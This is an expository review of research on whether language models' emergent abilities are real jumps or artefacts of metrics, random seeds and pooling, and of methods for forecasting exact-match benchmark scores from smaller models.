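Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained others to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. They trained 200 models at each size for addition and 250 for counting. At many sizes, the models split into a cluster that handled the longer problems well and a cluster that mostly failed, although models of the same size differed only in their random seed.

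For example, scores can jump suddenly as model size increases if each training run either learns a task and scores 90% or fails and scores 0%, and larger models are more likely to learn it.

| Relative model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | One possible single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 22.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| 8 | 75% | 67.5% | 90% |
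| 16 | 95% | 85.5% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but a researcher who trains one model per size sees the score jump from 0% to 90% between sizes 4 and 8. Nothing special happens between those sizes, and the jump could appear elsewhere in another set of five runs. With these probabilities, 68% of such experiments would show a single jump from low to high. In another 31%, a larger model would fail even though a smaller one had succeeded, and in the remaining 1% all five models would score the same.

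In Zhao and colleagues' counting models, one of the 250 seeds produced a curve with a sudden leap as size increased, and another produced an almost straight line. They picked these two, the most extreme cases, to show the range. Models of different sizes that share a seed aren't meaningfully related, so each curve amounts to one random draw per size.

If this kind of luck caused the 2022 jumps, some curves should go down as well as up. Scores were erratic on many of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues couldn't classify, which fits this explanation, but small test sets would also make scores erratic.

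The chance of success doesn't always change smoothly. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of addition runs that scored above 20%. It rose gradually as the networks got wider or deeper, except for a jump between two and three layers. The researchers take such a jump to mark the minimum capacity that the task needs. On the counting task, single-layer models all failed on the longer sequences, however wide they were. As deeper models got wider, their chance of success fell over part of the range and then recovered. Berti and colleagues omit these exceptions when they summarize success as rising smoothly and without reversals.

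This is some evidence that a task can be impossible for models below a certain size. But success may become possible well below the size at which a single scaling curve jumps.

Because exact match could have exaggerated the split between good and bad runs, the researchers also used a continuous metric. They took the highest loss on any single token in each answer, then averaged these values over the test. The runs still formed two clusters. The metric is strict even though it is continuous, since one bad digit determines the score for a whole sum. The researchers chose it because an average over all the digits would hide rare errors. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument covered non-linear metrics as well as discontinuous ones, so this result doesn't fully answer it.

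Zhao and colleagues used ordinary loss in an experiment with larger models. They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. The main text reports 80 random restarts for each mixture, but an appendix gives 20 for the larger model's tests of different mixtures.

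When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored almost 0%. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, every model scored around 25% or better. The larger model reached that level on the 10% mixture in every run. The smaller model's MMLU losses at 10% also clustered, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they formed a single group. The losses on the training text did form a single group, so the failures were not just runs where training had gone badly overall.

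However, a score near 0% is far below guessing, which means the model doesn't produce a valid answer such as A or B. The experiment therefore shows damaged models relearning the answer format, and provides little evidence about whether models gain exam knowledge suddenly. Format might also contribute to the bend that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, although their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format.

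A third experiment trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that has learned English grammar moves "does" to the front, while one that has learned a cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". The training questions fit both rules. The researchers trained 80 models in each setting and tested them on sentences that distinguish the rules. Models with three layers scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, and the clusters again appeared in the loss.

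The researchers also varied the share of training sentences that favoured the grammatical rule. When the share reached 10%, the average score over all seeds went from near 0% to about 80%. Averaging over seeds therefore doesn't smooth out every sudden change.

Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a model the size of GPT-3, which would be prohibitively expensive. The idea that luck contributed to the jumps reported in 2022 therefore remains a conjecture, but these experiments are a good reason to distrust any curve based on one training run per model size.

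### Sudden changes during training

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects the role of chance to what happens inside a network. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of digits that it had already seen once. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. The timing varied from seed to seed, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

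If training stops at a fixed point, a larger model is more likely to have learned the task by then. This is one way a sudden change during training can show up as a difference between model sizes.

In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct digit stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training, copies were saved 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. Probability is a continuous metric, but it can still exaggerate how sharply a model improves, because it depends exponentially on the loss. When the loss on a token falls from 6 to 3, its probability rises from 0.2% to 5%. A further fall to 0.5 raises it to 61%.

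Better evidence comes from the network's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. A transformer computes many of these patterns in parallel, in components called heads. Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns of up to 16 heads from a copy of the model saved just after it learned the task and inserted them into a copy saved just before. This recovered most of the improvement, so the sudden success corresponds to a change inside the network that researchers can find and transfer. The main tests used a single prompt per task, although the researchers report similar results with several.

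In one experiment, researchers trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task with 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss itself stayed flat for long periods, then dropped each time the model learned which inputs mattered for one output. When the researchers biased the model's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. Sudden drops like these are compatible with smooth scaling laws, as long as a language model learns its many skills at different times.

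Hong and Hong also looked for sudden changes during the training of a model with only 3.6 million parameters, which learned to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. They tracked the average word length, the number of correct and incorrect words, and the variety of vocabulary in its output. These measures changed together at an early point in training, when the model began to produce recognisable words instead of fragments.

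The change isn't visible in the model's loss, the reverse of the IPA case. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so small gains in accuracy on each letter could compound and explain the rapid rise in correct words. The study shows that small models can appear to reorganise suddenly, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the measures used.

### Changing the mix of training data

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. Each biography contained five facts, such as a birth city and an employer. The researchers varied the share of biographies in the training data and asked the models to complete sentences about these people. For a fixed share, models below a certain size recalled almost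 nothing. Above that size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. The threshold was higher when biographies made up less of the data.

The share of biographies had a similar threshold. A model with 70 million parameters recalled less than 1% of the facts when biographies made up 25% of the data, 7% at a share of 30%, 28% at 35%, 40% at 40% and 58% at 45%. Recall also bends upward here, then climbs fairly steadily. The 410-million-parameter model seems to jump, from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share, but the researchers tested no share in between.

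More training did not remove the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after 16 times as much training, when it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to competition for limited capacity. Suppose that the first unit of capacity used for web text lowers the overall loss by 10 points, the second by 5, the third by 3 and the fourth by 2. Each unit used for biographies lowers the loss by 4 points, and three units can hold them all. A model with two units does best by using both for web text, so it learns no biographies. A third unit lowers the loss more if it is used for biographies, and a model with five units learns them all. When the share of biographies rises, each unit used for them lowers the loss more, so smaller models start to learn them.

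The recall test requires an exact answer, but the researchers also found the transition in validation loss, so the metric can't be the whole explanation. They observed the same pattern when models had to calculate the slope between two points or find the largest of 30 numbers. On the second task, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples, far too few for it to have memorised the answers.

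The thresholds were also predictable, because the share of biographies needed to cross them followed a power law in model size. A sharp change can therefore be predictable if researchers know what to measure.

When Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 70-million-parameter model with three seeds, accuracy above the threshold varied by only about 3 percentage points, whereas Zhao and colleagues found two clusters. Three runs can't exclude such clusters, because if each run were equally likely to fall in either one, all three would fall in the same cluster a quarter of the time. The tasks also differ. Recall is averaged over 1.6 million separate facts, so luck probably cancels out, while adding very long numbers depends on whether the model has learned one general procedure. Gu and colleagues didn't repeat most of their other runs because of the cost.

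### Thousands of models at once

The main evidence against sharp transitions comes from a much larger collection of models. Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, analysed two sets of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The first set covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and the second covered 4,569 models on six harder benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the leaderboard's second version held 4,576 models when it closed in March 2025, so the second set covers almost all of it.

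Sun and Wang fitted curves relating score to model size and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. Performance changed gradually, often in waves, and levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. Beyond those sizes, gains became unpredictable and some scores fell. They call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

Pooling so many models can hide real jumps. Suppose that four model families each jump from 25% to 65% on a test, but at different sizes of 3, 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. The average across the families then climbs steadily, from 25% at 2 billion parameters to 35% at 5 billion, 45% at 10 billion, 55% at 20 billion and 65% at 40 billion.

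Sun and Wang's statistical model allowed for differences between architectures. But if the adjustment only moves each architecture's curve up or down, as in the simplest version of the method, it can't line up jumps that happen at different model sizes. The method also fits smooth curves, so it would make a real jump look like a gradual rise.

Pooling can also remove jumps for good reasons. A jump in one family may come from a lucky training run, a change in the training data, or a gap between model sizes, and averaging over thousands of models reduces the influence of any one of these. If an ability required a particular number of parameters regardless of training, the pooled data should show a rise at that number. Sun and Wang's result is good evidence against such a universal threshold. It doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues' claim about individual families, because they had already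 said in 2022 that thresholds aren't fixed.

Model size is also a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Du and colleagues found that scores follow the pre-training loss, which depends on training time as well as size. A leaderboard mixes models with very different amounts of training, so they would reach a particular loss threshold at many different sizes. Many of the models would also already be past such a threshold. The waves and declines could reflect which models people happened to submit at each size.

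The leaderboard mostly uses accuracy or exact match, which tend to create jumps, so if the pooled curves are gradual, a smoother metric can't be the reason. The difference must come from how the study combines its models. Settling whether individual families jump would require curves for each family, with several runs at every size.

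## Whether smooth measures predict exact-answer scores

### Wei's reply about exact answers

Wei's main reply to the scoring argument in 2023 was that even if every reported jump disappeared under a smoother metric, people who need correct answers would still see several sizes of model fail and then a larger one succeed. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei saw little use in giving it partial credit when the test is whether the model can add. Any rule for how much credit to give would also be arbitrary.

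Wei thought a smoother measure would matter a great deal if it worked as a surrogate metric, meaning that researchers could use it to forecast the exact score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. He described a test in which researchers would take the losses and scores of several small models, predict the loss of a large one, and convert that loss into an exact-match score. He called the accuracy of such a forecast an open question.

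This reply does not undermine the derivation by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, but it changes the question from whether the jump is real to whether anyone could have forecast it. That question is fair because unpredictability was half of the 2022 claim, but good forecasts based on small models would refute that half.

If exact match equals e^(−nL), as in the derivation, then anyone who can predict L, the loss per token, on an n-token answer can in principle predict the score. But the exponent magnifies errors, so a forecast of the loss can look excellent on a graph and still give a bad forecast of the score. For a 100-token answer, a predicted loss of 0.01 per token gives a score of 37%, but if the true loss is 0.02, the score is 14%.

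### From compute to a score

Forecasters must predict loss from compute, the probability of the right answer from loss, and a score from that probability. Scaling laws cover the first step, but loss on general text is a less certain guide to performance on any particular task. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss and capability correspond closely as long as the training data stay the same, even if the model's size, architecture or tokenizer changes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks.

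The last step causes more trouble than one might expect. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined it in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and models from five families. For each question, they measured how closely different scores followed training compute. The first score was the log of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. The next was the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options alone. Accuracy and the Brier score are both calculated from the options' shares.

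On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. The right answer's share of the probability across the answer choices had a correlation that high on only about 40%. Converting the shares into Brier scores made little difference, but converting them into accuracy weakened the correlations further. The measures ranked in the same order for most of the other benchmarks and model families.

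The correlations weaken because the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose a question has two options, and four successively larger models give the right one probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The remaining probability is split between the wrong option and all other text. The table shows two ways the wrong option's probability might change.

| Model | Right option | Wrong option, case A | Result in A | Wrong option, case B | Result in B |
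|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Wrong | 0.15 | Wrong |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | Right | 0.25 | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Right | 0.35 | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.22 | Right | 0.38 | Right |

The right option's probability rises by the same amount each time, but the model starts to answer correctly at the second size in case A and at the fourth in case B. Accuracy can even fall while the right option's probability rises. If the right option goes from 0.10 to 0.20 and the wrong one from 0.05 to 0.25, the larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer twice the probability that the smaller model did. Wei had pointed to tasks where scores drop over several model sizes before rising sharply, and doubted that a different metric would make them predictable. Competition between options can produce such a curve, and it can't be detected from the right answer's probability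 alone.

The right option's share of the options' combined probability determines whether a model answers correctly when there are two options, but not when there are four. A model that gives the right option 0.4 answers correctly if the other three get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.6. Suppose the right option's share rises from 0.30 to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 across four models of increasing size. If the other options split the rest evenly, all four models answer correctly. If one wrong option gets 0.50, 0.48, 0.46 and 0.44, only the largest model does.

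The Brier score has the same problem, because it also depends on how much probability the wrong options get. In the earlier dispute over LaMDA, using the Brier score made jumps disappear, but a smooth curve doesn't mean that scores can be reliably predicted from compute.

Part of the drop in correlation is arithmetic, though. On a single question, accuracy can only be 0 or 1. If only the largest quarter of models gets a question right, the highest possible rank correlation between accuracy and compute is about 0.75, however consistently the models improve with compute. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that fluctuations in the probabilities of wrong options don't average out over a benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the answer. This is a good reason not to calculate a benchmark's accuracy from average probabilities, but accuracy itself may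 still follow a regular curve when averaged over thousands of questions.

As a remedy, the researchers propose fitting a separate scaling curve to every wrong option of every question, though they left the attempt to others. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, which gives some hope that this could work. But among questions where the right answer has the same probability, the wrong options' probability varies by several orders of magnitude.

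### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

The best-known early forecast is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which describes predicting the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI didn't publish the details of its method and said that some abilities remained hard to predict. The smaller models could already solve some of the problems, so this was an easier case than the one Wei had in mind.

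Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to forecast emergent abilities from models that seem to score zero. Their method, PassUntil, has the model answer a question repeatedly until it succeeds, up to about 100,000 times. One success in 50,000 attempts gives a success rate of 0.002% instead of 0. This meets Wei's objection because the researchers measure how often the model gets the exact answer, rather than a substitute.

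The researchers trained two series of models on different data. They fitted a curve to results from models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. The curve, e^(−cN^(−α)), has the same form as the 2023 derivation. They fitted it to each question separately, and also used the loss for questions that the small models almost never solved.

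| Task | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate | Error relative to actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The abstract gives the error of 0.05%, which is the best of the four and probably partly luck. A simpler fit to each benchmark's average was off by 9% to 21%. Emoji Movie is a BIG-Bench task in which the model names a film from a string of emoji. People often cite it as emergent, but here its exact score improves steadily from a very low level.

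The forecasts extend only to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, or about 2.6 times the compute. That model still fails at least 94% of the time on every task, so Hu and colleagues forecast the low, early part of the curve, not the steep rise. PassUntil is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where a model can often succeed within a few attempts by guessing.

On five of another group of eight BIG-Bench tasks, in which the model has to follow unusual patterns in its input, success rates grew faster than the fitted law allows. Compounding errors can't explain this. If each step of an answer improves at its own rate, the hardest step increasingly limits the success rate, which should then grow more slowly than the law predicts. Hu and colleagues suggested that the network might contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a better one taking over at larger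 sizes. They had only 20 questions per task, and they fitted this explanation to the results afterwards without using it to make forecasts. But if they are right, even very precise measurements of small models could lead to forecasts that are much too low.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, forecast where a rise would begin instead of how high the score would go. Smoother metrics did not satisfy them, partly because they still saw jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored models by probability. Their method relies on finetuning, or further training on examples of a task. Finetuned models start to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models without finetuning, so a weaker model can show the rise. More finetuning data moves the starting point to a still higher loss.

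The researchers finetuned copies of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data. They then fitted a curve to the loss at which the rise began, E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, where D is the number of examples, and extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. They checked this forecast against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and on all four benchmarks it was within 0.1 of the loss at which the rise actually began. When they left out the better-trained copies, they could forecast the rise from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement.

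Snell and colleagues also applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2 models and a difficult programming benchmark called APPS, on which even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 lower than that model's, which they estimated would take roughly 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in the predicted loss corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in model size, about as large as the distances over which the method worked. Some individual forecasts also failed, including one on GSM8K that used more training than a successful one.

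Developers more often use a two-step fit, which is close to the test Wei proposed. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They fitted the loss on each benchmark's correct answers as a function of model size and training data, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, as Meta's developers had done for Llama 3. They used these fits to predict the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which took about 80 and 200 times as much compute to train as the largest small model.

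On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the forecasts came within 2 percentage points for both targets. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but the choice of question format made forecasting easier. In a multiple-choice test, the model can either assess the full text of each answer or see the options listed and pick a letter. Bhagia and colleagues used the full-text format because small models improve steadily in it. Their forecasts therefore don't cover the letter format, where scores jump because the ability to pick the right letter doesn't appear until models have several billion parameters.

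### How often a simple curve fits

These successes might reflect a careful choice of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tested this with published results on 46 tasks. A straight line closely fit the relationship between the score and a transformed version of the loss on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, were too noisy to fit, had no trend, or followed an S-shaped "breakthrough" curve.

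Lourie and colleagues arrived at the 39% by sorting curves after seeing all the points. They didn't fit the small models and then check the prediction against a larger one, so the figure doesn't measure how often forecasts succeed. A task that passed their test could still depart from its trend at the next model size. A task could also fail the test because its curve is S-shaped, although the two-step method routinely fits such curves. The figure does show that nobody should assume a task follows a simple trend without checking.

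Lourie and colleagues' comparison of two separate projects is more troubling for forecasters. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one project and followed a clean trend in the other, even though both had trained models on the same body of text. The projects differed in architecture, prompts and the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. So some of the irregularity comes from how researchers set up their experiments, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques might remove it.

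Writers in 2026 still describe the record as mixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that choosing the metric carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) calls scaling laws for tasks noisier and less reliable than those for loss, but adds that accuracy often follows a simple power law when researchers control how they train the models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* repeats a version of Wei's objection, that smooth losses on a task avoid the brittleness of accuracy but may not track the performance people care about.

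### Newer forecasts and the problem of zero scores

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) argued in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that the intermediate loss is unnecessary. They predicted accuracy Q directly from compute C with the formula −log Q = A/C^α. This is the 2023 derivation with compute in place of model size, now used as a practical forecasting tool rather than to explain jumps away. On twelve benchmarks, forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times the compute missed by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K.

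Krajewski and colleagues say that the two-step method does worse because errors from each step add up. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with errors above 30 points when they skipped the intermediate loss. The results don't necessarily conflict, since Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated much further and from much smaller models. More importantly for Wei's argument, Krajewski and colleagues excluded models within 5 points of chance from the fit because those scores were too noisy, so their formula works for models whose scores have already begun to rise.

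Other recent forecasts are just as accurate. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses a two-step forecast for each of 17 tasks and predicts a combined score of 0.384 for a model left out of the fit, whose actual score was 0.387. This is one forecast of an average, so errors on separate tasks can cancel. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted formula with a neural network trained on the histories of many earlier models. The network uses a model's past accuracy as well as its losses on individual tokens. Its mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve.

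Zero scores remained the hard case until van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information out of models that fail almost every question. They make the benchmark easier by degrees. In one version the model sees the first part of a worked solution, and in another it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has the solution influences each token the weaker one writes. Scores rise smoothly as the hints get stronger, and a stronger hint has much the same effect as more compute. The researchers therefore fit one curve to both:

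score = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of compute, H is the strength of the hint and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A and B are the curve's upper and lower limits, and F is a floor that allows for a flat stretch. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test. The method assumes that hints and compute trade off at a constant rate. This assumption held well for the third kind of hint and less well for the others.

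Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast a model's score on GSM8K, a set of word problems that Du and colleagues had listed among tasks with a loss threshold. They based the forecast on smaller models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, which solved about 2% of the problems or fewer without help. The larger model had a thousand times as much compute and solved 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 points. A standard curve fitted to the smaller models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the larger model's compute.

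Across several model families and harder tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 21-point error comes from fitting a curve to scores near zero, which hardly constrain it. In one case that curve predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%. The long-range forecast on GSM8K also needed several training runs at most model sizes. With one run per size, the average error tripled, from 3.3 to 10.2 points, which fits the earlier evidence that random seeds can change a scaling curve. The method also needs a worked solution for every problem, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody knows how to demonstrate.

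The same study tested whether a smooth measure, the loss on worked solutions, could rank models by their true scores. The researchers used seven models that almost always failed on AIME, a mathematics competition, and another seven that almost always failed on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two rankings agreed at 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, so the loss was almost no help in predicting which model would get more of the exam's questions right. The models had nearly equal abilities, however, which makes ranking them harder than forecasting a large improvement within one family.

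The table compares the main forecasts by how much more compute the target model had and by how each group dealt with scores near chance.

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Treatment of scores near chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 2.6 times | Sampled up to 100,000 answers | 0.05% to 19% of the actual score |
| Snell and colleagues | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Finetuned the small models | Within 0.1 of the loss where the rise begins |
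| Bhagia and colleagues | 80 and 200 times | Chose a format in which small models improve | About 4 points on average |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 times | Left them out | 2 points on average |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, GSM8K | 1,000 times | Gave hints | Under 3 points |

Researchers have partly answered Wei's open question. They can sometimes forecast exact scores from models that almost always fail, so a flat curve doesn't prove that a later rise is unpredictable. But the best long-range forecast from near-zero scores came from making the test easier, and smooth metrics alone have been less successful for such forecasts.

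Most of these results are also backtests, in which the larger model already existed and the researchers left its score out of the fit. A backtest is much stronger evidence than a curve drawn through all the points, but researchers can still compare several methods on the held-out models and recommend the one that did best. Bhagia and colleagues compared different intermediate losses this way, and Krajewski and colleagues compared two formulas. Snell and colleagues' forecast for LLaMA 2 concerns a model larger than any in the series, which avoids this problem but also means nobody has been able to check the forecast.

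## How both sides narrowed their claims and redefined "emergent"

### The Stanford paper and its publicity

The people who had started the dispute were qualifying their claims while other researchers tested forecasts. In the limitations section of the 2023 Stanford paper "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer and colleagues write that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages. They add that nobody should read the paper as claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

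In the same section, Schaeffer and colleagues conceded that the best metric arguably depends on what people want, and that they knew of no studies on whether human judgement has thresholds. If people treat a sum as either right or wrong, exact match measures what they care about, which was Wei's main point about exact answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also called for more work on a rival explanation by Michaud and colleagues, in which text consists of many separate subtasks, or "quanta", and larger networks learn more of them. A network could do a task that needs several quanta only once it had learned them all, so the jump would have a cause inside the model.

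Schaeffer and colleagues claim more in their abstract than in their limitations section. In the April 2023 preprint, they wrote that their explanation "suggests that existing claims of emergent abilities are creations of the researcher's analyses". They cut that sentence from the version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but its abstract still attributes emergent abilities to the choice of metric, without restricting the claim to some abilities.

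The publicity made stronger claims than the paper. Ten days after the preprint, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published a news item titled *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). The headline turns the paper's question into a statement, and a subheading says that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. Schaeffer himself contributed to the tone, telling the press office that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

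According to Stanford HAI, 25 of 29 metrics showed continuous, linear growth instead of jumps. In the conference paper, 35 of 39 metrics have no jumps on Wei's list. The absence of a jump does not establish linear growth in either case, because a metric on which every model fails would also show no jump. The promise about general intelligence has even less support, since it rests on rescored arithmetic, a few multiple-choice tasks and some small image networks.

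Some readers noticed the gap immediately. In a forum discussion of Schaeffer and colleagues' preprint, one commenter agreed that many claims of emergence were overrated but called the title and abstract "overclaiming clickbait", because small models plainly can't do chain-of-thought reasoning. Another defended the paper as a set of suggestions for making abilities more predictable, and thought only the title was provocative.

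In February 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that the abilities develop gradually "depending on how you measure them". Sanmi Koyejo, the Stanford paper's senior author, told the magazine that strong claims of emergence have as much to do with measurement as with what the models are doing. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, praised the paper but said that some jumps remain under continuous metrics.

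Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in the same article that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when. This is only half right, since the derivation gives the loss at which an exact-match score will rise sharply. But using it to predict when that will happen requires a forecast of the loss on the task.

Some writers still used the paper less carefully. A 2024 column from the education company DeepLearning.AI cited it under the headline *Why science fiction scenarios of AI's emergent behavior are likely to remain fictional*.

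Schaeffer's own statements became milder. In May 2023 he said that the mirage disappears once researchers change the metric. In September 2024, on a podcast by the AI company Imbue (*Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford*, 2024), he said "the jury is definitely still out" on whether the changes are real, and that maybe models can have emergent abilities. He now said the paper's main lesson was that forecasters need to consider how the model improves, which metric they use and how much test data they have.

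### What Wei conceded

In his 2023 post, Wei also conceded that some tasks that look emergent under exact match improve smoothly under another metric, and that noise might explain some of the reported abilities. He still considered the overall evidence overwhelming and many of the cases "very solid", and he continued to defend the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable.

These two positions are compatible. If the metric explained the jumps on 30 of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks on Wei's list and something else explained the other 37, Schaeffer and colleagues would be right that some reported abilities are mirages, and Wei would be right that many are not. They could still disagree about the proportion, which neither side estimated. The Stanford finding that 92% of the jumps appear under two metrics doesn't provide it, because it doesn't show how many jumps disappear under a different metric.

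Wei also reported a flaw in the 2022 definition that the linguist Tal Linzen had pointed out to him. A network with one or two parameters can't do anything, so every ability a large model has is "not present in smaller models". Linzen suggested specifying a minimum size for the comparison. Wei thought few people would make this objection, but it shows that the definition needs another condition, such as a sharp rise or a failed forecast, to separate emergent abilities from the rest.

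### Barak's hurdle

In December 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak tried to combine the two positions in a post titled *Emergent abilities and grokking*. "Grokking" is a related effect in which a network memorises its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later, and quite abruptly. In the subtitle, Barak asks whether such changes are fundamental, a mirage, or both.

Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of her jumps (the smooth metric) increases gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle (the abrupt metric) rises sharply. Suppose her jumps have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. If she averages 90 centimetres, she clears the hurdle about 2% of the time. She clears it half the time if she averages 100 centimetres, and about 98% of the time if she averages 110.

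Barak agreed with Schaeffer and colleagues up to this point but denied that every sudden ability is therefore a mirage. Reasoning tasks often require a model to get many steps right in sequence, so errors compound over the steps as they do over the digits of a sum.

Schaeffer and colleagues distrusted the jump because of this compounding, while Barak thought the same compounding was a reason to expect jumps in tasks that matter. They agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether a jump explained this way should still be called emergent.

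Barak goes beyond the Stanford paper by arguing that people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. A developer might then forecast a new model's loss precisely without knowing which tasks it will be able to do that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

Barak's own research on parity is an example. In a parity task, a network has to work out whether the number of ones among some of its input bits is odd or even. He and his co-workers found that both the error and the loss dropped abruptly during training, while the network's weights on the relevant inputs grew more gradually. The weights were a smoother measure of progress than the loss, but the researchers had to know which inputs were relevant to find it.

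Later forecasts partly support Barak. The most successful forecast from near-zero scores predicted performance across a thousandfold gap in compute, much more than a factor of ten, but it gave the small models hints taken from worked solutions. That required somebody to know already how to break the problems into steps, so the obstacle Barak described remains for tasks that nobody can yet break down.

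### Definitions after 2023

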